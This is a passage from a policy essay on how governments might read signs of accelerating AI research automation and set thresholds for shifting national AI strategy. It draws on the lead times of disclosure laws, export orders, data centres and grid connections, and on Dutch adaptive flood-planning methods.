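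None of the three laws requires a developer to report how much of its research AI does or how much faster that research has become. A legislature that wanted those figures would have to pass a new law, and such laws are slow to take effect. California's took effect a year after it was introduced. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026.

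### Proposals for better reporting, and the case for secrecy

In its comments on the US AI action plan, METR advised the government to measure research automation inside the leading developers and to prepare a reporting requirement for training runs above a certain size. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants visibility into internal deployments and mandatory incident reports because he thinks voluntary ones "have proven insufficient." LawAI published his remarks after a panel on AI agents that had escaped containment.

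Others would have companies publish the evidence itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if an evaluator delivers only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can reach their own conclusions, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly evaluator. She also wants rival developers to learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it.

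Companies object to disclosing this kind of information when it concerns how fast they are progressing. Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Its reason for the redactions in METR's report was that the details could help rivals speed up. That concern is serious for a frontier-first state, because an exact account of how a company doubled its pace would be among the most useful things a rival could read, and publishing it could speed up the whole field.

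More readers also mean more targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credits on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

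The case for secrecy is much weaker for summary figures than for methods. A company could report its acceleration factor every quarter, and the date most of its staff got each new model, without revealing its methods. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* similarly asks companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for handling them, but not everything about their models. In late November, OpenAI published data on its models' perplexity over time, according to Mowshowitz. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so outsiders can use it to track progress without relying on public benchmarks.

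The underlying evidence could go to a few cleared officials. They don't work for competitors, which removes much of the commercial objection, but the evidence could still leak. Lack of trust may be a bigger obstacle. The Center for American Progress notes that Anthropic has been fighting the Department of Defense in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk". A company in such a dispute has good reason to show the government as little as possible. An agency that can read the records but has no power over contracts or releases might get more cooperation.

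The most far-reaching proposal is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China would let each other see all AI research, then negotiate over anything that alarmed them. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that roughly anyone could see what any AI researcher sees and run any experiment that researcher can run. That would nearly eliminate the first delay, but it would also eliminate most of the leader's advantage in algorithms. It therefore makes sense as part of an arms-control agreement, but hardly at all for a state still trying to win.

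### How fast an emergency power can move

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter tells a single company that it needs an export licence for particular goods, without public rulemaking. Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

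On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June (DW), and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had taken two of the world's most capable models off the market within a day and allowed them back within three weeks.

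It moved quickly because it already had the legal power and consulted few people. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). The policy process behind the decision was slower, beginning with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 66 days before the letter.

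The letter also changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions like these could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models. For an adoption-first state, the damage could outlast the restriction, because foreign customers have seen that they can suddenly lose access to an American model they depend on.

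An emergency order works well for stopping something, but it can't get a data centre built. It could keep a dangerous model away from foreign buyers, and the clause about employees suggests it could even restrict some use inside a laboratory.

Ordinary export rules take longer to get right. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in November Nvidia announced the A800, a chip designed to fall just below the limits. The department extended the restrictions to the A800 in October 2023, after Chinese companies had had 11 months to stockpile it legally.

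### How slowly physical capacity follows

Colossus, the computer that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024, is the fastest-built large AI data centre of recent years, but it is a misleading guide to build times. xAI says the work took 122 days, but the company used an empty factory and ran the computer partly on gas turbines brought to the site while it waited for more grid power.

A purpose-built site takes longer. In Abilene, Texas, a data centre for OpenAI took about 15 months from the start of construction in June 2024 until its first computers were running by September 2025. The landowner had already arranged a large grid connection. But Dominion Energy, the utility for most of Northern Virginia's data centres, said in 2024 that connecting a new site of more than 100 megawatts could take up to seven years. New power plants also wait for grid connections. Lawrence Berkeley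 National Laboratory found that a typical American plant finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

Chip factories take longer to build than data centres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. At first, it had to send the chips to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

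Defending model weights against the most capable states is slow work that takes more than software. RAND researchers concluded in 2024 that no company could yet do it, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. The work also requires specialised hardware, secure buildings and vetted staff, which a company can't easily add to a data centre that is already running. Within weeks, a government can require companies to use better passwords and give fewer people access, but those measures won't stop a determined intelligence service.

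The main tools of an adoption-first strategy take months to put in place, even though they don't need new power lines. The White House ordered a revision of the federal rules for buying AI in January 2025, issued the new rules in April and applied them to new tenders from about October. A supplier may then need more than a year to get military accreditation. Export measures also take months. Washington and Abu Dhabi announced a major AI partnership in May 2025, and in November the Commerce Department authorised a large sale of advanced chips to the Emirati company G42. President Trump ordered a programme to export complete American AI systems in July 2025, and in October officials were still asking the public how it should work.

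### Which tools can wait for a sign?

The table adds the two delays. It allows four months to detect a change, because METR published its report 113 days after 15 July, the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold. The last column assumes that the country needs the result 15 months after the change, as in the earlier example where the pace of progress doubled.

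| Tool | Recent case | Time to act | With detection | Can it wait for the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order on a named model | Anthropic, June 2026 | Less than a day | 4 months | Yes |
| Data centre in an existing building with its own power | Colossus | 4 months | 8 months | Yes, if chips and turbines are available |
| Licences for a large chip export | G42 | 6 months | 10 months | Yes |
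| New procurement rules | Federal AI purchasing, 2025 | 8 months | 12 months | Barely, and not with a year of accreditation |
| Repair of a chip export rule | The A800 | 11 months | 15 months | Only just |
| Disclosure law | SB 53 | 12 months | 16 months | No |
| Purpose-built data centre with grid power arranged | Abilene | 15 months | 19 months | No |
| Security against the most capable states | No developer by 2024 | Probably years | Probably years | No |
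| Chip factory | TSMC Arizona | About 4.5 years | Almost 5 years | No |
| Large new grid connection | Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Over 7 years | No |

These are single cases, and a government in an emergency could act faster than some of them suggest. Congress can pass a law in days when it is frightened enough. The order of the list is more reliable than the exact number of months.

Better reporting would help only modestly. If companies sent officials monthly figures and detection took one month instead of four, a government would gain three months for every tool. The disclosure law would then arrive in time, but the monthly figures depend on that law already being in force. The Abilene data centre would still be a month late, and a seven-year grid connection would be late under any reporting system.

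Dividing the slow projects into stages helps more. Abilene took 15 months partly because somebody had already arranged the grid connection. A government can secure land, permits and a place in the grid queue years ahead, then wait for a sign before buying the chips, which cost much more. It can also draft chip rules with likely loopholes in mind, and pay for the design of secure data centres before deciding how many to build. Reserving a grid connection may keep a factory or a town waiting, but most of these early steps are useful even if AI advances slowly, because hospitals and manufacturers also need the electricity.

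### Who gains from a distorted sign?

Companies are most tempted to look fast to investors or safe to regulators when they are near a threshold. A company that must do more once its acceleration factor reaches 2 has an obvious reason to report 1.9, and the estimate is so uncertain that an outsider could rarely prove bad faith.

The June action may have made companies less candid. Anthropic publicly described Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April, and by June the government had taken the model's successors off the market. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before launch and then had to limit the launch. Even if both decisions were justified, other developers could conclude that telling the government about a dangerous ability hurts their business.

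This kind of silence makes the absence of a report less reassuring but, unlike false alarms, doesn't make reports less convincing. Under the earlier assumption, a doubling of research pace has a 50% chance of happening in a fast world and a 10% chance in a slow one. If companies report 90% of real doublings and never invent one, a report should raise the government's estimate of the chance of a fast world from 30% to 68%, and silence should lower it to 21%. If companies report only half because they fear restrictions, a report should still raise the estimate to 68%, but the government misses half of the doublings instead of a tenth. Silence should then lower the estimate only to 25%, and officials who don't know that companies have become more secretive will be too reassured and lower it to 21%.

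One remedy is to make hiding information riskier than disclosing it. A government could promise that a voluntary report won't by itself trigger a ban, heavily penalize withholding a required one, and protect employees who come forward. The promise would be hard to believe if the government hasn't published its rules for restricting a model.

Foreign rivals are harder to check, because Washington can't send evaluators to Hangzhou or Beijing. CAISI and AISI can test the models that Chinese companies release, but a laboratory may hold back its best one, as American laboratories do. On Epoch's index, open-weight models were about 8 points behind the best public closed models in early 2026. If American officials compared their own companies' internal models with China's released ones, they might see a gap of 13 points. If Chinese developers were also keeping 5 points in reserve, the real gap would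 still be 8. (This treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on Epoch's.)

A rival can also look stronger than it is, sometimes without lying. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, and in January 2025 many commentators took this as proof that export controls had failed. DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

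Physical evidence is harder to fake. A large AI data centre needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and substations. These signs show how much research a rival could automate, but not whether the rival has started automating it.

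## What rule should turn the signs into a change of strategy?

Even good signs are of little use to a government that hasn't decided how to respond to them. Sullivan and Feldman propose that American intelligence agencies track how fast the frontier advances, how quickly others replicate new capabilities and how Chinese investment shifts, and use this to revise the odds of each of the eight worlds. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, would test policies against those worlds, and the government would keep a plan ready for each. Senior officials would recommend changes when a different world began to look "most likely".

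The proposal doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, how long it must last, or whether anyone must act on it. "Most likely" is also a misleading standard when there are eight worlds. Suppose the agencies give World Seven, where progress levels off and copying is easy, a 22% chance. They give the other three worlds without superintelligence 6% each, and the four worlds with it 15% each. World Seven is the most likely, so the government keeps its adoption-first strategy, even though its agencies put the chance of superintelligence at 60%.

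The standard also leaves out what is at stake, since a 20% chance of disaster can justify expensive precautions. Sullivan and Feldman partly allow for this by advising the government to guard against the worst worlds, even if those are unlikely, and to check which policies it could reverse. But they don't say how likely a bad world must be before a given precaution is worth its cost.

### Planning for assumptions that may fail

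RAND developed a method for such problems for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer simply extrapolate from current trends. In this method, called assumption-based planning (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993, *Assumption-Based Planning*), planners start with an existing plan and list the assumptions whose failure would force major changes to it. They then choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. Shaping actions try to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better. Hedging actions prepare the organisation for its failure.

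One of their examples is the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the North Atlantic that depended on high gas prices. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union, and Shell's planners saw that better relations could end this limit and lower prices. They listed people whose rise would signal such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Meanwhile, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided paying high prices for oil fields, two hedges that didn't require it to be confident that prices would fall. When oil prices later fell, it could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months before.

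An adoption-first strategy assumes that no rival's lead at the frontier will last. A widening capability gap would be a signpost that this assumption is failing. Supporting open-weight models, which help followers keep up, would be a shaping action, and reserving power for a future data centre would be a hedge.

Dewar and colleagues also give a test for which actions can wait. Planners ask whether they will get a warning, and whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect. If the warning would come too late, they should consider acting now. If they expect no warning, they can wait only if the action would still work once the assumption has failed. By this test, a state can wait for a sign before issuing an emergency order, but not before arranging a large grid connection.

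Dutch water planners face a similar problem, because large flood defences can take 20 to 30 years to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) treat every policy as having a tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objectives. They estimate when each policy would reach that point in different futures, and draw a diagram of the policies a government could switch to. For the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in droughts, they estimate that the existing plan would last about 30 years and that improvements could add about ten. The government can use that time, provided it does nothing now that rules out the larger measures it may need later.

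A government must decide whether to change strategy well before the tipping point at which its current strategy fails. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, find the decision date by subtracting the time needed to implement the next measure from the date of the tipping point. If an adoption-first strategy would fail in 2031 in a fast world, and secure data centres take three years to build, the government must decide by 2028, when the strategy may still look successful.

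### When the signal comes too late

Studies of these adaptive plans have found that the most convincing signals often come last. In one exercise, researchers showed students and water professionals a simulated century of Rhine flows, a few decades at a time. Almost all of them chose to do nothing after seeing the flows to 2025, and again after seeing those to 2050. By 2075 there had been two extreme flows, and everyone wanted to act immediately. No more extreme flows came before 2100, and some participants concluded they had invested too late or in the wrong things.

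Extreme flows are also poor signals because they are rare and vary so much by chance that a trend can stay hidden for decades. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen therefore recommend indicators closer to the cause, such as average river flow. They simulated a future with 4 °C of warming by 2100, and in half of the records a trend in the shortage of rainfall became statistically clear between about 2025 and 2035. Indicators of damage persuade officials more easily but tend to come later. For AI, the same reasoning favours measures of research automation over productivity and employment figures.

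Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen also suggest requiring stronger evidence for larger steps. They would call a trend a strong signal if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, and a weak one if chance would produce it up to 25% of the time. A weak signal is enough to start research and preparations, but a large investment usually needs a strong one. They make an exception for measures that take decades and would come disastrously late if a government waited for a strong signal. The government may have to begin these on a weak signal or none at all.

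An indicator can also miss the change that matters. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) tested indicators for the Afsluitdijk, a dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea. The average rate of sea-level rise reliably showed when a faster rise had made the dam unsafe, but it missed an equally dangerous increase in storm strength. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, detected both. Similarly, a government that watches only software benchmarks might miss rapid progress in robotics or chip design.

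### When is shifting worth the cost?

Let $p$ be the probability of a fast world. Let $B$ be the benefit of shifting to a frontier-first strategy if the world is fast, and $C$ the cost of shifting if it is slow, both compared with staying adoption-first. Shifting is worthwhile on average when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which means when

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If $B$ is four times $C$, the threshold is 20%. The state should then shift even if it thinks a slow world is three times as likely as a fast one. Waiting until a fast world is more likely than a slow one makes sense only if $B$ and $C$ are equal.

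This formula compares acting now with never acting, but a state can often wait for more evidence. Suppose waiting a year would show whether the world is fast, and would lose only a quarter of $B$ if it is. Acting now rather than waiting then gains only that quarter. With $B$ still four times $C$, the threshold rises to $C/(C+C)$, or 50%. A year of evidence would probably not fully settle the question, so the threshold would be between 20% and 50%. If a measure takes so long that a year's delay would lose nearly all of $B$, the threshold stays close to 20%.

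$C$ is lower when a decision is easier to reverse. Suppose a state is considering a $10 billion data centre that would bring a net benefit of $12 billion in a fast world. If the building would be worthless in a slow world, $C$ is $10 billion. If hospitals and firms could use it instead, and the state would recover $7 billion, $C$ falls to $3 billion.

The state could also spend $0.2 billion on land, permits and a grid connection first, then wait for a sign before building. Suppose that by acting on the sign, it would finish in time in half of fast worlds and build unnecessarily in 5% of slow ones. In a fast world, it would gain an average of $5.8 billion, which is half of $12 billion minus the initial $0.2 billion. In a slow world, it would lose an average of $0.35 billion, which is the initial $0.2 billion plus 5% of $3 billion.

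| Decision | Benefit in a fast world | Cost in a slow world | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a data centre with no other use | $12 billion | $10 billion | 45% |
| Build one that hospitals and firms could use | $12 billion | $3 billion | 20% |
| Secure only the land, permits and grid connection | $5.8 billion | $0.35 billion | 6% |

A government can therefore set a separate threshold for each step of its strategy. It should secure the site at a 10% chance of a fast world, and build the data centre at 30% if the building has other uses. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* makes a more general case for such hedges. It argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world probably won't resolve until the change is almost here, when only hasty responses will be possible.

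The formula's main weakness is that nobody can measure $B$. A minister who thinks $B$ is 99 times $C$ would shift at 1%, while one who thinks they are equal would wait for 50%, so two officials can agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree about strategy. $B$ also depends on how rivals react. If a shift leads a rival to start racing too, the state gains less in a fast world and loses more in a slow one, so the threshold rises.

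### Do three signs count three times?

If three signs each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and are independent, they multiply the odds of a fast world by eight. From a starting point of 30%, the chance rises to 77%:

$$\frac{3}{7}\times2\times2\times2=\frac{24}{7},\qquad \frac{24}{24+7}\approx 77\%$$

But suppose the signs are longer time horizons, a faster rise in the ECI and a developer's report of faster progress, and all three rest on the same benchmarks. One flaw in those benchmarks could produce all three signs. If the signs fully duplicate one another, they count as one, and the chance rises only to 46%.

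Real signs usually overlap only partly, so officials should ask how likely the next sign is in each world, given the signs already seen. Suppose that once the horizons have grown longer, the ECI has a 95% chance of speeding up in a fast world and 85% in a slow one. Its likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1. If the same is true of the developer's report, the three signs together raise the chance of a fast world to 52%, much nearer 46% than 77%. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen warn that monitors who don't correct for such correlation will be overconfident.

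*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* proposes four criteria for choosing signposts: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Parsimony is a reason to leave out a fourth index built from familiar benchmarks, while completeness is a reason to add evidence that could be wrong only for a different reason than the benchmarks. For example, a flaw in a benchmark would not explain a developer's decision if it turned away paying customers to free chips for research.

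A government can also choose how many signs it needs to see before taking each measure. Suppose two independent signs each have an 80% chance of appearing in a fast world and a 20% chance in a slow one. If the government acts when either appears, it will act in 96% of fast worlds but also in 36% of slow ones. If it waits for both, it will act in just 4% of slow worlds but will miss 36% of fast ones. Acting on either sign suits cheap preparations, where missing a fast world is the worse mistake. Waiting for both suits measures that would be expensive to reverse, if there is enough time to wait.

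### When should a state shift back?

A state that has shifted to a frontier-first strategy should not switch back as soon as the chance of a fast world falls below the original threshold, because switching is expensive. Suppose a frontier-first strategy is worth $90 billion more than an adoption-first one in a fast world and $10 billion less in a slow one, and that switching to it costs $10 billion. Then $B$ is $80 billion and $C$ is $20 billion, so the threshold for shifting is 20%.

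Once the state has shifted, it can't recover the $10 billion it spent on switching. If switching back costs $5 billion, it should return only when

$$(1-p)\times10-p\times90>5$$

which means when the chance of a fast world is below 5%. Between 5% and 20%, it should keep whichever strategy it already has. Without this gap, a state whose estimate moved between 18% and 22% would pay for a change of strategy each time. Expert opinion about AI timelines swung much further than that in 2025 and early 2026.

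It may also be harder to recognise that a danger has fallen than that it has risen. The plan for the Afsluitdijk allowed the Dutch to replace part of the dam with a more natural shoreline if the risk of failure turned out lower than expected. Raso and colleagues found that the highest water level of each year, which worked well for detecting rising danger, could not reliably detect falling danger. Adding data from four neighbouring stations helped, though a noticeable risk of error remained. They also assumed that the stations' readings were independent, so the extra data would help less if one storm raised the water at all five.

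The clearest sign for returning to an adoption-first strategy would be a stall in time horizons that isn't caused by a lack of harder tasks. But by the earlier estimate, a stall lowers the chance of a fast world only from 30% to 11%, which is still too high for a full return. Another sign would be the acceleration factor falling towards 1 at several developers, measured against the same baseline.

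Falling investment would also be evidence of a slow world, but weaker evidence than it seems. Sullivan and Feldman warn that investors may panic about a bubble before AI reaches its full potential, or keep spending long after the technology has matured. Suppose a sharp fall has a 10% chance of happening in a fast world and a 30% chance in a slow one. If the fall were independent of a stall in horizons, the two together would lower the chance of a fast world from 30% to 4%, just enough to justify returning. But investors who have seen the stall are likely to cut their spending in either world, so the cuts would add little evidence. Officials should wait for a different kind of evidence, such as firms giving up frontier models even for their most demanding work.

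A state can also return to adoption-first in stages. It can first end whatever costs most to continue, such as subsidies for very large training runs, and keep its grid connections and security staff, which cost little to hold and would take years to replace.

### How the rule differs between states

The same evidence can justify different decisions in different countries, because $B$ and $C$ depend on what a state already has. The ratios below are illustrative.

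| State | What shifting mainly means | $B$ divided by $C$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with leading developers | Protecting model weights, and securing chips and power for research | 4 | 20% |
| A close follower | Moving scarce chips from adoption to frontier research | 2 | 33% |
| A middle power with no leading developer | Securing access to models, computing power and alliances | 9 | 10% |

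For a country with leading developers, such as the United States, $B$ is only what the government adds to a race its companies are already funding. The government may add most in areas that companies neglect, such as defending model weights against foreign intelligence services. Officials can also influence companies without spending much. Sullivan and Feldman point out that when officials call AI leadership a national priority, investors expect favourable rules and may respond more strongly than they would to a slow appropriation from Congress. A shift therefore takes little public money to start, but a mistaken one is harder to reverse because companies will have built for it.

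A close follower, such as China, is less sure that an all-out effort would succeed. $B$ might be four times $C$ if success were certain. If the effort has only a 50% chance of working and achieves nothing otherwise, $B$ is effectively twice $C$ and the threshold is 33%. The follower also gives up more by shifting if it has few chips and its factories are using them well. But it may have less time to decide, because the leader's best models are hidden and the gap could widen quickly once AI does most of the leader's research. It should therefore start early on what takes longest, especially chip production, and wait longer before moving its existing chips away from adoption.

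A middle power with no leading developer can't choose to be first at the frontier, but it can try to secure access to frontier AI and enough computing power to use it. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ahmed and Chorev, 2026) describes a growing belief among states that deep dependence on others is a weakness. After the American order of June 2026, Anthropic disabled two leading models the same day, which showed how quickly access can end.

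Such a state could sign long-term contracts with developers in more than one country, and build data centres that can run open-weight models if a supplier withdraws. It could also trade things its allies need, such as electricity, chip-making equipment or sites for data centres, for guaranteed access. In World Two, where superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China isn't racing, Sullivan and Feldman recommend that Washington give allies and partners secure access to AI while limiting its wider spread. A country will probably get better terms if it negotiates before access becomes scarce.

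The threshold for a middle power is low because most of these measures also help adoption. If a $2 billion computing centre would be worth $1.5 billion to local firms in a slow world, the net loss $C$ is $0.5 billion. If it would bring a net benefit of $4.5 billion in a fast world by keeping essential services running when access to foreign AI ended, the threshold is 10%. The threshold is higher for measures that don't help adoption. A middle power that tried to train its own frontier model would bear much of a leader's cost with little chance of success.

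### Fixed triggers or judgment?

A government could commit in advance to change strategy when its estimate passes a threshold, or leave the decision to officials at the time. Critics of fixed thresholds can point out that companies and rivals would know which figure to distort. Crossing a well-known threshold could also cause panic, with rivals starting to race and ministers approving every measure at once because the moment seemed historic. A fixed list of signs can also miss a development nobody foresaw.

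On the other hand, officials without a commitment tend to wait for a disaster, as most people did in the Rhine exercise. Forethought expects that many ministers who hear that the timing of advanced AI is uncertain will assume whichever date they prefer. A prior commitment makes that harder. It also saves months of argument, which can matter more than a slightly better estimate.

The Dutch have tried something in between. Their Delta Programme, which prepares the country for floods and droughts, has a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy. According to Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, the group gave an early warning that sea-level rise might accelerate. The programme responded in proportion to this weak signal, commissioning more research without changing its main plan or declaring an emergency.

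In AI policy, automatic triggers make most sense for cheap steps with long lead times. Officials could secure a grid connection once the estimate reached 6%, without further approval, and a false alarm would waste little. For a large measure that is hard to reverse, the trigger should instead set a deadline for a decision. If the estimate passed 20%, for example, the cabinet would have 30 days to approve the measure or record why it had refused. A company would then gain less by distorting a single figure, because no major decision would follow automatically from it.

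The government could publish the signs it watches but not the weight it gives each one. A group outside the ministries that would spend the money should make the estimate, since choosing a trigger is partly political. Raso and colleagues point out that different people lose out when a government acts too early than when it acts too late. No list of signs will cover every surprise, so ministers should remain free to act before a trigger is reached, but should have to justify any delay after it.
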